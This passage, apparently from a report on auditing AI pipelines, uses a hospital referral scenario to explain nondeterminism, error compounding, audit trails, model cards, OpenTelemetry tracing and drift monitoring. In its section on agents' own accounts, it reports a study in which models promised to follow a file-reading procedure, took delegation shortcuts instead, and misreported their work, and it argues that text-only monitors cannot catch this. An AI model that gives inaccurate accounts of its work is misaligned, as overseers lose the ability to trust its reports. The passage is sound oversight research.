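| Complete prompt, including standing instructions and examples | A small change in wording may change what counts as a diagnosis |
| Settings, such as temperature, length limit and random seed | They affect which words the model chooses and where it stops |
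| Text the model received, including any retrieved documents | Staff may since have corrected the scan or updated the documents |
| Pipeline plan and the row's path through it | A smaller model, a stored result or a retry may have produced the row |
| Original output, before any clean-up | It is the only direct evidence of what the model wrote |

Even with all of this, the output may differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature zero, the result can still depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. The size of a batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round as they add. With rounding to two decimal places, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 from left to right, but 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. If the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, a tiny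 rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Fixing the random seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls random sampling, while differences between batches come from the arithmetic. Engineers can remove the batch effect. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but the first version of its fix reduced the amount of text the system could process by about 61.5%.

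These differences are often small. Lin and colleagues ran each question 50 times at temperature zero. Depending on the model and collection, the most common answer appeared word for word in 93% to 99% of runs on average, and answers with the same meaning made up 97% to 99.8%. A 1% difference would still affect 100 rows in a set of 10,000 letters. An auditor should rerun a disputed letter many times and report how often the diagnosis disappears.

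A change by the provider is harder to deal with. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and offers a system fingerprint to help them track changes. The hospital could detect a change from a new fingerprint but could not use it to restore the old system. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor cannot rerun the step. The hospital could avoid this by running a model whose weights it holds. Failing that, it could at least run BLIP soon after extraction and store the passage with the row.

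### How errors add up over five steps

Even a complete explanation of one row does not show how many others are wrong. The earlier estimate of 490 faulty letters a month assumed that each of the five steps was right 99% of the time. At 98%, again with independent errors,

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so about 90.4% of letters pass through without an error. Of 10,000 letters, about 960 have at least one.

An accuracy of 98% may be optimistic for a language model. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), models scored roughly 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1 when filtering rows. These scores compare whole sets of selected rows, so they don't measure the share of letters a model would get right. If extraction were right on 90% of letters and each of the other four steps on 98%, about 1,700 letters would contain an error.

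Errors at different steps are probably not independent either. A blurred scan can cause errors at several steps, and a long letter may be difficult for every model that processes it. If each of the five steps is wrong on 2% of letters, the number of letters with errors could range from 200, if every step fails on the same letters, to 1,000, if no letter has more than one error. The estimate of 960 is therefore close to the maximum.

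Errors also carry over to later steps; for example, a missing diagnosis can lead to a low ranking. This makes the classifier's error rate depend on that of the extraction step, though it does not increase the number of affected letters. But a later check may catch a mistake before it reaches the patient.

The hospital can measure the overlap by following a random sample of letters through the whole pipeline and checking the output of every step. In a sample of 300, errors would affect about 29 letters if they were independent and about six if they overlapped completely.

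## Recording how a model was trained, changed and approved

An error rate measured in one month may not hold in the next if the hospital has changed a model in between. Suppose the hospital replaced its urgency classifier on 9 March and the agent made the late booking on 23 March. The auditor has to find out which version ranked the letter, what data the hospital trained it on and who approved it.

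### What experiment trackers and version stores record

Machine-learning teams often try many versions of a model before choosing one, and they use experiment trackers to keep the attempts apart. Two widely used trackers are MLflow and Weights & Biases. An engineer adds a few lines of code to the training program, and the tracker saves a record of each run. The record usually includes the start and end times, the settings, the accuracy after each pass through the data, the version of the code and the files the run produced.

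DVC tracks versions of data. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, handles very large files poorly, so DVC stores the data elsewhere and leaves a small text file in Git with a hash of the data. An engineer who goes back to the code from 3 March can then retrieve the training rows used with it, as long as the hospital has kept them.

With these tools, the auditor could probably find out how the hospital trained the new classifier, but it is harder to establish who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues point out that such tools serve developers and often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. The tracker might show that version 4 found more urgent letters than version 3 in a test. It would not normally show that the clinical lead had asked for a second test on handwritten letters, or that a manager had agreed to go ahead without one. A team can type an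 approval into a notes field, but an ordinary training run does not require it.

Trackers also hold many model versions that are never used on patients. To find the one in use on a given day, the auditor needs records from the deployment software, which may use a different name for the same version than the tracker does.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Written documents can supply some of the missing context. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its source and intended use. A system card covers a whole product, including the instructions and safety filters around the model. The hospital's model card could state that the classifier was meant only for adult patients, which no tracker would record by itself.

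Such a document can become out of date even if the model is not retrained. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model itself, such as further training, from changes to the system around it, such as new filters or a rule that sends some requests to a different model. They also include differences between a company's chatbot and its API. They argue that most current governance frameworks focus on the model, although many changes happen in the surrounding system.

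The model name on a card can later refer to a different model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but has moved the name to newer models several times. A card written for the first model may still describe it accurately, but would mislead a customer who uses the name today.

### How complete these documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and apparently latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether they publish a change log and a policy for numbering and retiring versions.

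The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project, adds that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic model information, such as size and architecture.

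The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several of them stricter. Fewer companies also wrote their own reports. Fourteen did so in 2024 but only seven in 2025, when the researchers compiled the other six reports from public information. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

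In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, whose weights anyone can download, and found model cards for 498. About 75% had fields about safety, but these often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how anyone had tested it. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms the documentation contained, so a hospital cannot assume that a popular model is well documented. Popularity seems to be more closely linked to documentation for datasets. Zou and colleagues at Stanford analysed 7,433 dataset cards in 2024 and found that popular datasets tended to have fuller ones, with 86% of the top 100 completing every suggested section.

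Chae and colleagues also found that cards rarely disclose when a developer has trained a model on another model's output. A hospital that adapts such a model cannot tell where its behaviour came from. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that not knowing the other model's sources compounds the uncertainty. Open releases can omit this information too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

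Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) proposes a way to do this, partly because documentation is poor. Of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face at the time, about 60% had no model card or one with no useful information about the model they came from. Many of the other cards named only the original ancestor, not the immediate parent.

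### An audit trail from pretraining to incidents

Ojewale and colleagues specify what their audit trail should record at each stage of a language model's lifecycle, and most of these records apply equally well to the hospital's classifier.

| Stage | Technical record | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest round of training | Sources, licences, filtering, dataset versions, training settings | Permission to start, exceptions for particular sources, terms of release |
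| Choice of a base model | Exact version, where it came from, licence | Who is responsible, which uses are intended or excluded |
| Adaptation and testing | Data, code and settings, or versions of the instructions and tools; test results | Permission to use the data, decision that the model is ready |
| Deployment | Version in use, time and place, instructions, settings, filters | Approval to go live, limits of any pilot, who may reverse the change |
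| Operation | Amount of use, regular checks, signs of drift, incidents | Who investigated an incident, what they decided, what must follow |

Every event has the same core fields: its identifier, time, system, actor and type, the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment, and free-form details. Two hashes link each event to the one before it so that later changes can be detected, and a signature is optional. Sectors can add their own rules in a profile, and one for high-risk systems might require an approval before any event that marks a completed deployment. The core has no field for an individual case, so the hospital would have to put the letter's identifier in the free-form details.

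Small pieces of code called emitters write the events. Ojewale and colleagues built several into an open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail. One attaches to a common training program and records the settings, test results and saved versions. Another registers datasets, and a third runs in the web server that serves the model and records hashes of each request and response. Engineers can use a general-purpose emitter for anything else.

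People use a command-line tool to record their decisions as approvals, risk waivers or attestations. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits an exception for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a statement that something is true, such as that the hospital holds the right licence. For each event, they enter the responsible person, the reasons, the models or data concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents. The hospital would still need a way to confirm that the clinical lead made the entries under their name.

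The library adds each event as a new line in a text file. A larger organisation could use a database that prevents later edits, or several companies could share a ledger run by a neutral party. Through the design's interface, auditors can search, verify and export records, and compare two versions of a model. Looking at the records can also create an event, so others can later see who inspected what. The library checks for alterations and allows simple filtering, but it does not offer the whole interface.

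### Which classifier ranked the late patient's letter?

With such a trail, the auditor might find the following events. The event types are from the design, and the details are invented.

| Time | Event type | Identifiers | Actor and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:10 | DatasetRegistered | rows-7 | Data team: 100,000 rows from step 3, with a hash of the file |
| 2 March, 15:40 | Approval | rows-7 | Data protection officer: permits use for training |
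| 3 March, 18:00 | FineTuneStart | urgency-4, rows-7 | Training program: code version, settings, random seed |
| 4 March, 02:15 | Evaluation | urgency-4 | Test program: found 96% of urgent cases among typed letters |
| 5 March, 11:30 | RiskWaiver | urgency-4 | Head of appointments: no test on handwritten letters required until 31 March |
| 6 March, 16:00 | Approval | urgency-4, ranking-live | Clinical lead: permits use on all letters, citing the test and the waiver |
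| 9 March, 07:00 | DeploymentCompleted | urgency-4, ranking-live | Release software: replaces urgency-3 for all letters |
| 20 March, 14:22 | InferenceResponseMetadata | urgency-4, ranking-live | Web server: letter 48213, with hashes of the row and the score |

The auditor should start from the last event, because the version that matters is the one that ranked the letter on 20 March. The booking date could be misleading, because if the letter had been ranked on 6 March and then waited in a queue, version 3 would have scored it. The hospital should also record the version with every ranking, since deployment dates don't show which version was used if two run side by side during a trial.

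The auditor can trace the identifier urgency-4 to the training run and then to rows-7, the exact training data. The two approvals show who allowed the hospital to use the data and the classifier. The auditor can also see what evidence the clinical lead relied on, if the hospital has kept the test report as well as the reference to it. The waiver was still valid on 20 March. If it had expired on 15 March, the hospital would have been breaking its own conditions from that day, even though nobody had changed the classifier.

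If the family doctor wrote "urgent" in the margin, the missing test on handwritten letters gives the auditor a lead, but it does not prove that the new version caused the delay. The auditor could run versions 3 and 4 on the late patient's row. If both ranked it low, the change of version probably did not cause the delay.

Ojewale and colleagues showed that their library can write technical events and human decisions to one file and check the file for changes, and they included a short sample log from their example programs. Their hospital and bank scenarios are hypothetical. They did not test the design in a working organisation or ask auditors to use it to investigate a real failure. They describe the extra effort and computing overhead as modest but report no measurements. They also acknowledge that long-running systems could produce millions of records, and that pipelines with several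 models would need matching formats and a way to connect their events. The hospital's five-step pipeline is this kind of system, so it would be a harder test than the examples.

### What the hospital cannot record about a rented model

The hospital could record all these events because it trained and ran the classifier itself. For the language model at step 3, it can record why it chose the supplier, which model name it used, and what it sent and received. It has no access to the supplier's training records and may not learn of later updates to the model. These gaps can bias an investigation. If the hospital's trail contains only one change in March, the new classifier, the auditor will suspect the classifier, even if the supplier altered the language model in the same week.

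In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of a rented model stays accurate. In September 2025, four language models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors of the other models also favoured elite universities, to different degrees.

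Only one model allowed a comparison under the same name, so the study cannot show how common such changes are. It does suggest that an old audit may be right about the direction of a bias but wrong about its size. Facchini uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind a name. Customers may get little warning of either. The providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to the promised period.

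Abraham and Bucknall looked for public information that would let a customer connect the model in use to the model the provider tested. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to select one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
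| A central list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A way to link a response to the tests of the version that produced it | 0 of 9 |

One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. The zero in the last row seems fairly reliable, because the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and software guides for counterexamples. The zero covers only public information, and a large customer might negotiate for more information in a private contract.

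The hospital can take some precautions on its own. It can store the version details it needs for reruns and choose a dated version where the supplier offers one. *AI Assurance* (2026) also recommends running the same test prompts continuously, since providers do not always announce updates. These tests might show that extraction had changed around 12 March, but the hospital would still have to ask the supplier what had happened.

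### Shared identifiers and component lists

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations link their audit trails without sharing them in full. The supplier would publish a signed reference to an event in its log, along with a few non-secret details, such as the model version and hashes of its files. The hospital would store this reference with its own events. An auditor could then confirm that the two records belong together without reading the supplier's confidential material. Facchini goes a little further and wants every response to identify the version that produced it.

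Both ideas depend on the supplier issuing a new identifier whenever it makes a relevant change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) shows how a stable identifier can hide such a change. It studied a public registry of servers that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of 8,900 servers with more than one recorded version, 370 (about 4%) kept the same registry identity while their declared address moved to a different host. Most of these moves may have been innocent, but neither the registry nor a user could distinguish a planned move from a takeover. The supplier's identifiers would therefore have to cover filters, instructions and routing as well as weights, and the hospital would need a contract that requires this.

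An AI bill of materials gives more detail. It is a machine-readable list of a model's version, licence, training datasets and related files in a standard format, much as a software bill of materials lists the parts of a program. If a dataset turned out to contain faulty diagnoses, the hospital could search its lists for every model trained on it.

Lists that software generates from public information still lack much of this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but 20 of those points were for basic fields that the software filled in for every model. Coverage of the model-card section, which includes training data and limitations, averaged 19.5%. About 73% of the lists included a licence, 39% named a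 dataset, and only 211 lists had a description with real content. Some of these gaps may exist because the software missed information written in ordinary text.

Developers could produce better lists by compiling them during training, while the information is still available. Erfan and colleagues cite AIBoMGen, a tool that generates a signed list during training, with hashes and details of the data and computing environment. If the hospital downloaded a model with such a list, it could hash its own copy and check that the result matched the hash in the list. The hospital never receives the weights of a rented model, so even a complete, signed list would not prove that the supplier was running the model described in it.

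## Recording what deployed models and agents do

Even if the hospital can't verify which model its supplier is running, it can record how its own systems use that model. For an agent, the usual record is a trace, which consists of timed steps called spans. Each span has an identifier and usually stores the identifier of the span that started it, so software can display the run as a tree.

Consider a booking that the agent made on 23 March for another urgent patient. The calendar had nothing free within two weeks, so a clerk had to approve a later date. The main spans might look like this, with further model calls between them:

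| Span | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | 09:30:00–09:37:12 | The agent handled the booking from start to finish |
| Model call | 09:30:00–09:30:03 | The model requested the patient's details |
| Database query | 09:30:03–09:30:04 | The database returned the diagnosis and urgency score |
| Calendar search | 09:30:06–09:30:36 | The calendar did not reply within 30 seconds |
| Calendar search | 09:30:38–09:30:40 | The same search succeeded and found a date 17 days away |
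| Approval | 09:30:45–09:37:05 | A clerk read the proposal and accepted the date |
| Booking | 09:37:10–09:37:12 | The calendar confirmed the appointment |

An engineer can see that the clerk's decision took most of the seven minutes. An auditor would rather know which patient this was, what dates the calendar offered and what the clerk saw before agreeing. The trace contains these details only if the hospital stored the right fields.

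### Which fields a trace has to contain

OpenTelemetry publishes naming rules, called semantic conventions, so that different tools store the same information under the same name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, searches and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. In April 2026, the main fields were as follows:

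| Span | Always required | Required where available or applicable | Recommended | Only if someone switches it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Operation, provider | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; type of error | Model that answered, settings, token counts | Message content |
| Model call | Operation, provider | Requested model, conversation identifier, random seed, type of error | Model that answered, temperature, reason for stopping, token counts | Standing instructions, input, output, tool definitions |
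| Search of a document collection | Operation | Data source, provider, type of error | Server address | Query, documents found |
| Tool call | Operation | Type of error | Tool's name, type and description; identifier of the call | Values passed to the tool, result |

The database query, both calendar searches and the booking would normally be tool calls. Under the April rules, a tool span could meet the strict requirements by recording only the operation "execute_tool", which would leave almost no fidelity under the five conditions described earlier. Datadog (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, reports that version 1.41.0 of the conventions made it mandatory to include the tool's name in the span's name, so an auditor should at least see "execute_tool book_appointment". The trace omits the values passed to the tool, including the patient and the date, unless someone opts in.

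For the failed calendar search, the trace would record a short error type such as "timeout" and no result, because the result field is only for successful calls. A timeout is ambiguous, because the calendar may have carried out the request but failed to reply. That hardly matters for a search, but if the booking timed out and the agent tried again, the patient might have two appointments. The auditor would need the calendar's log to find out whether the first booking went through.

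There is no standard way to record the clerk's approval. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes scores and explanations from an evaluator who judges a model's response, but nothing for a person who authorises an action. The hospital could add its own span with the clerk's name, the proposed date and the decision, but other organisations' tools would not be able to interpret it.

### Prompts and outputs stay out by default

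OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for handling a model's input and output text. By default, tracing software records none of it. Developers can instead put the text on the spans, which suits testing before release or systems whose storage complies with privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and leaving only a reference on the span. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) points out that a company's tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than its database.

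The default protects patients but leaves an auditor without the text. Separate storage would suit the hospital best, because engineers could see the times and errors but only an authorised auditor could open the letters.

The April conventions had no common format for the references, so an auditor's software may not be able to follow them automatically. They also allowed tracing software to shorten long messages. If a model received a six-page letter with a diagnosis on page five, but the log kept only the first two pages, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had never received the diagnosis.

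Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. Software can decide whether to keep a trace when the run starts, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available by then: the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port. None of these fields indicates how urgent the patient is or whether the run will fail. If the hospital kept one trace in ten at random, it would have a 90% chance of discarding the late patient's. With 10,000 letters a month and about ten spans for each booking, the hospital would have only about 100,000 spans a month to store, so it has little reason to sample.

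### The conventions are still changing

Both documents had the status "Development" in April, so their field names could still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project has since transferred the conventions to a separate repository and no longer maintains the old page. The new repository existed by May. It had no official release by 21 August, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry, and Holloran wrote on 4 December that everything in it was still marked "Development".

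OpenTelemetry has replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name" and removed the old field for prompts without a direct replacement. The April documents told existing tracing software to keep using the old names until a user switched to the new ones. Two programs at the hospital could therefore use different names on the same day, and an auditor who searched for only one name would miss some of the records. The hospital should store the version of the conventions with every trace.

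Fields with the same name can also hold different quantities. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from earlier requests, while Anthropic's excludes it. Suppose each request contains 3,000 tokens of cached instructions and a 1,000-token letter. If a developer copies the providers' figures without adjusting them, the OpenAI trace will show 4,000 input tokens and the Anthropic trace 1,000. An auditor might then suspect that the Anthropic model never received its instructions. Under the conventions, the field should hold the full total, but each developer has to do the addition correctly.

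Tools are gradually converging on these names. Datadog describes a component that translates two rival vocabularies, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, into OpenTelemetry's. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began publicly testing a feature that sends traces of Claude agents to a customer's existing tools. But some tools require more than the conventions do. Honeycomb, a commercial observability service, requires a conversation identifier on every span so that it can group an agent's steps, whereas OpenTelemetry requires one only where it is available.

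Someone also has to write the code that produces the spans, which OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes as substantial engineering work for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code, and a program called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry. Engineers review the plan and the code. This could help tracing keep up with new software, but human review still matters because a check on telemetry can't easily catch an action that produces none.

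### What a trace usually leaves out

Even with every optional field switched on, a trace mainly records what happened and in what order. In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose a fuller record called execution provenance. This is a graph that links the steps of a run and the information they used or produced, with each link labelled by the type of relation.

In the booking, the trace shows that the model received the calendar's list of free dates before it proposed a date, so the list may have contributed to the choice. Wang and colleagues call this a candidate link, meaning that content could have passed from one item to the other but nobody has established that it supports the conclusion. To establish support, the auditor would have to check that the proposed date was on the list and that no earlier date was suitable. A link in the graph is also stronger evidence if software observed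 it during the run than if a language model inferred it afterwards.

A record of supporting evidence is also not enough by itself, because different runs can have the same evidence. The list of free dates supports the chosen appointment whether the clerk approved it before the agent booked it or an hour after. An auditor needs the order of the steps to tell whether the agent broke the approval rule.

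Retries can be hard to see in a trace. Holloran explains that one model-call span should cover any automatic retries, so that the recorded time matches the real wait. If a call failed twice and then succeeded, an auditor would see only one slow call. The calendar searches are separate spans because the agent itself retried, but no standard field marks the second as a repeat of the first.

Fallbacks cause a similar problem. If the main model is overloaded, the hospital's software might send the request to a smaller one. An auditor could detect this by comparing the requested model with the one that answered, but the log may omit the second because recording it is only recommended. The provider's name can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry notes that many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them to another company's model, so tracing software can label a span "openai" when OpenAI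 didn't produce the answer.

Suppose the booking agent asks a second agent to arrange an interpreter. A span for the second agent's run, nested inside the first agent's span, would show which agent called which, and standard fields give their names and versions. But the fields listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* do not cover what authority the first agent handed over or whom it was acting for. If the second agent belongs to another company and starts a new trace, the hospital may be unable to link the two runs.

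The origin of a remembered fact is probably the hardest to recover. For example, the agent might read an email about a temporary closure in January and store a note that the heart clinic does not accept new patients on Mondays. In March, it skips a free Monday appointment because of that note. The March trace might show that the agent read the note, but the email appears only in the January trace, which the hospital may have deleted. A conversation identifier would not connect the two traces if they came from separate conversations.

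The hospital could avoid this by storing with each note its source, its date, the run that wrote it and any later changes. If the agent combined several messages into one note, the hospital would need to keep links to all of them. Wang and colleagues regard such lineage as part of execution provenance. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to final action, so it is hard to compare how well tools preserve it.

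There is little direct evidence about how well real agent software records its actions. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, but these are indirect evidence about auditability. A security weakness may let an attacker change a log or make an agent act outside its normal controls, which would undermine the record. It doesn't show that anyone has done so, or that the log lacks a needed field. A project with no findings could still keep no useful records. The total also depends on the size of the projects and what the scanner looks for. A better test would be to run the agents on known tasks and see how many of their actions an auditor could reconstruct from the records.

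### Why an agent's own account cannot fill the gaps

When a trace is incomplete, the agent's own account of what it did may not be reliable. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow a procedure after agreeing to it. In one task, the user told the model to "open each file individually using the Read tool—no scripts, no agents". The model also had tools that let it delegate the work and process many files at once. Shin compared the model's promises with the log of tool calls that the surrounding software recorded, and planted errors in the files to help check whether the model had done the work.

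Shin defines the compliance gap as

CG = VCR − ACR

where VCR is the verbal compliance rate, based on what the model says it will do or has done, and ACR is the actual compliance rate according to the log. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, so its gap was 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible. Under the default wording, none of the six models tested followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. The whole study consisted of 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions.

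The models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but instructions to mask personal data only 4% of the time. When Shin removed the delegation tools, compliance with the file-reading procedure rose from zero to about 75%, although one table in the paper gives 100%. The hospital should therefore remove the tool that makes a shortcut possible, where it can, rather than rely on telling an agent to avoid the shortcut.

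Shin attributes the gap largely to training that rewards what a model writes without checking what it does, and uses a mathematical model to argue that such training makes a gap inevitable. The result for audit trails suggests that the gap can still be very small on some tasks. Shin's explanation is that training rewards the act of writing out reasons.

Nine raters who read only the text, without being told which models had complied, identified none of 15 compliant sessions. Their agreement with one another was 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Tossing a coin would have identified seven or eight, so the raters probably tended to assume that the models had not complied. Language models used as auditors scored 40%, and the best reached 60%.

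Shin also argues that better readers would not solve the problem. The argument uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let B be the model's behaviour, T the text it writes, and V the verdict of an observer who sees only that text. Then

I(B; V) ≤ I(B; T)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The verdict cannot contain more information about the behaviour than the text does. If a model writes "I read all 50 files" equally often whether or not it read them, that sentence reveals nothing about what it did, and neither an expert nor a more capable model can do better than guess.

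Shin concludes that no observer can detect the gap from text alone. That is stronger than the inequality supports, because text sometimes contains clues, as when a summary misses an obvious planted error. The argument is sound for accounts that would read the same either way, and an auditor who has only the text often can't tell whether an account is one of these. This does not depend on how often a particular model misreports its work, which matters because the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old and newer ones may comply more often.

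Suppose the hospital tells its booking agent to open each urgent patient's letter before offering a date, and the agent later reports that it read all 30. The report may help the auditor decide where to look, but the auditor should check it against the record of the agent's actions. That record should show 30 calls to the document tool, each with a different letter number. The numbers will appear only if the hospital has switched on recording of the values passed to tools. A single call that summarised the whole folder would contradict the agent's report. Even 30 separate calls would not prove that the letters affected the agent's choices.

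### Storing and searching long runs

Keeping that record becomes expensive when an agent makes hundreds of model calls in one run. The optional input field holds the chat history sent to the model, so the record of each call can repeat everything that came before it. If every call adds k tokens to the history, then n calls store

k(1 + 2 + … + n) = k·n(n + 1)/2

tokens of input. With k = 1,000, a booking with four model calls stores 10,000 tokens. An agent that makes 500 calls while working through a backlog stores about 125 million, although only 500,000 of them are distinct. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 500 MB where 2 MB would do.

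The hospital can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and listing the relevant message identifiers on each span. The lists have to be exact, because agents often shorten or summarise their history when it gets too long. Otherwise, an auditor might assume that the model's input still included a warning that the software had removed an hour earlier.

Long runs also cause problems for tail-based sampling, in which a system waits until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. Such a system can keep every run that ended in an error, but Datadog reports that the OpenTelemetry component responsible loses the data it holds in memory whenever it restarts. In May, any configuration change caused a restart, although the project had accepted a plan to limit this. A booking that waits overnight for a clerk is much more likely to lose data this way than one that takes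 seven minutes.

Traces are also hard to search. An auditor may want to find every urgent booking more than two weeks ahead that followed a calendar error and had no approval. That search depends on the order of the spans, a date among the values passed to a tool, and the absence of an approval step. Summary metrics cannot support this search. To limit costs, one component that Datadog describes even strips labels with too many different values, such as user identifiers, from metrics, and a letter number is that kind of label.

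The hospital could make such searches easier by copying the letter number, the urgency, the date offered and the approval identifier onto each booking span. The auditor could then find suspicious bookings without opening any patient's letter, but would still have to check the clerks' records before calling a booking unapproved.

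## Detecting that a deployed system has become worse

A search of the traces can find a booking that broke a rule, but to tell whether the pipeline makes more mistakes in June than it did in January, the hospital has to compare many letters over time and work out which changes matter.

### Two kinds of drift

Suppose a group of family doctors adopts a new letter template that puts the suspected diagnosis in a box at the top instead of in the last paragraph. Each diagnosis should still get the same rank, but the letters now differ from those the classifier was trained on. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

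Now suppose the letters stay the same, but new clinical guidance makes iron deficiency in older patients a reason for an urgent appointment. A letter that was correctly ranked as routine in April should be ranked as urgent in June. This is concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to correct outputs. The classifier still applies the old guidance, so its accuracy falls as soon as the new guidance takes effect.

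*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives clinical examples of both, such as a new blood test whose results are not comparable with the old one's, and new treatment guidelines. It also describes label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter. Several of these changes can happen together. For example, new guidance might also lead doctors to refer more patients and write different letters.

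### How a monitor raises an alarm

A simple monitor for the new template could track the length of the letters:

1. The hospital sets aside a reference sample of 1,000 letters from January, when staff had checked that the pipeline worked well.
2. Each week, it draws a live sample of 500 new letters.
3. Software calculates a test statistic, a number that measures how much the two samples differ.
4. The software compares the statistic with a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed.
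5. If the statistic is above the threshold, the software sends an alarm to a named member of staff.
6. That person looks for the cause and decides how to respond, for example by retraining the classifier or sending the affected letters to clerks.

A standard choice for the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

where F₀(x) is the share of reference letters with at most x words, F₁(x) is the same share for the live letters, and the maximum is over all values of x. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the sample sizes. Suppose the largest gap is at 200 words, with 40% of January's letters at or below that length and 55% of this week's. Then D = 0.15. The threshold is 1.36 × √(1,500 / 500,000), or about 0.074, so the monitor raises an alarm.

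With 10,000 letters in each sample, the threshold would drop to about 0.019, so a gap of two percentage points would trigger an alarm. A busy hospital can therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter.

Choosing the right response depends on diagnosing the cause correctly. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that mistaking a change in the inputs for a change in how common a disease is can lead to an adjustment that makes a model's probabilities less accurate.

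### Why input drift is a poor guide to accuracy

Accuracy can fall without any input drift, for example when the guidance changes but the letters do not. Inputs can also drift with little effect on predictions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model with 48 inputs that the Israeli health provider Clalit uses to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Clalit reran the model with and without a correction for the shift, at three-month intervals up to September 2024. The paper suggests that the predictions changed little, but warns that the same drift in a more important input could have affected them.

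Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for changes in the data and for worse performance. For performance, they test whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is the accuracy before deployment, M₁ is the accuracy now, and τ is the largest fall that clinicians would tolerate. In their scheme, the performance test follows once a data test has found a change. If the hospital tested only the letters at the first stage, it would never reach the second after a change in guidance, so it should check accuracy on a regular schedule as well.

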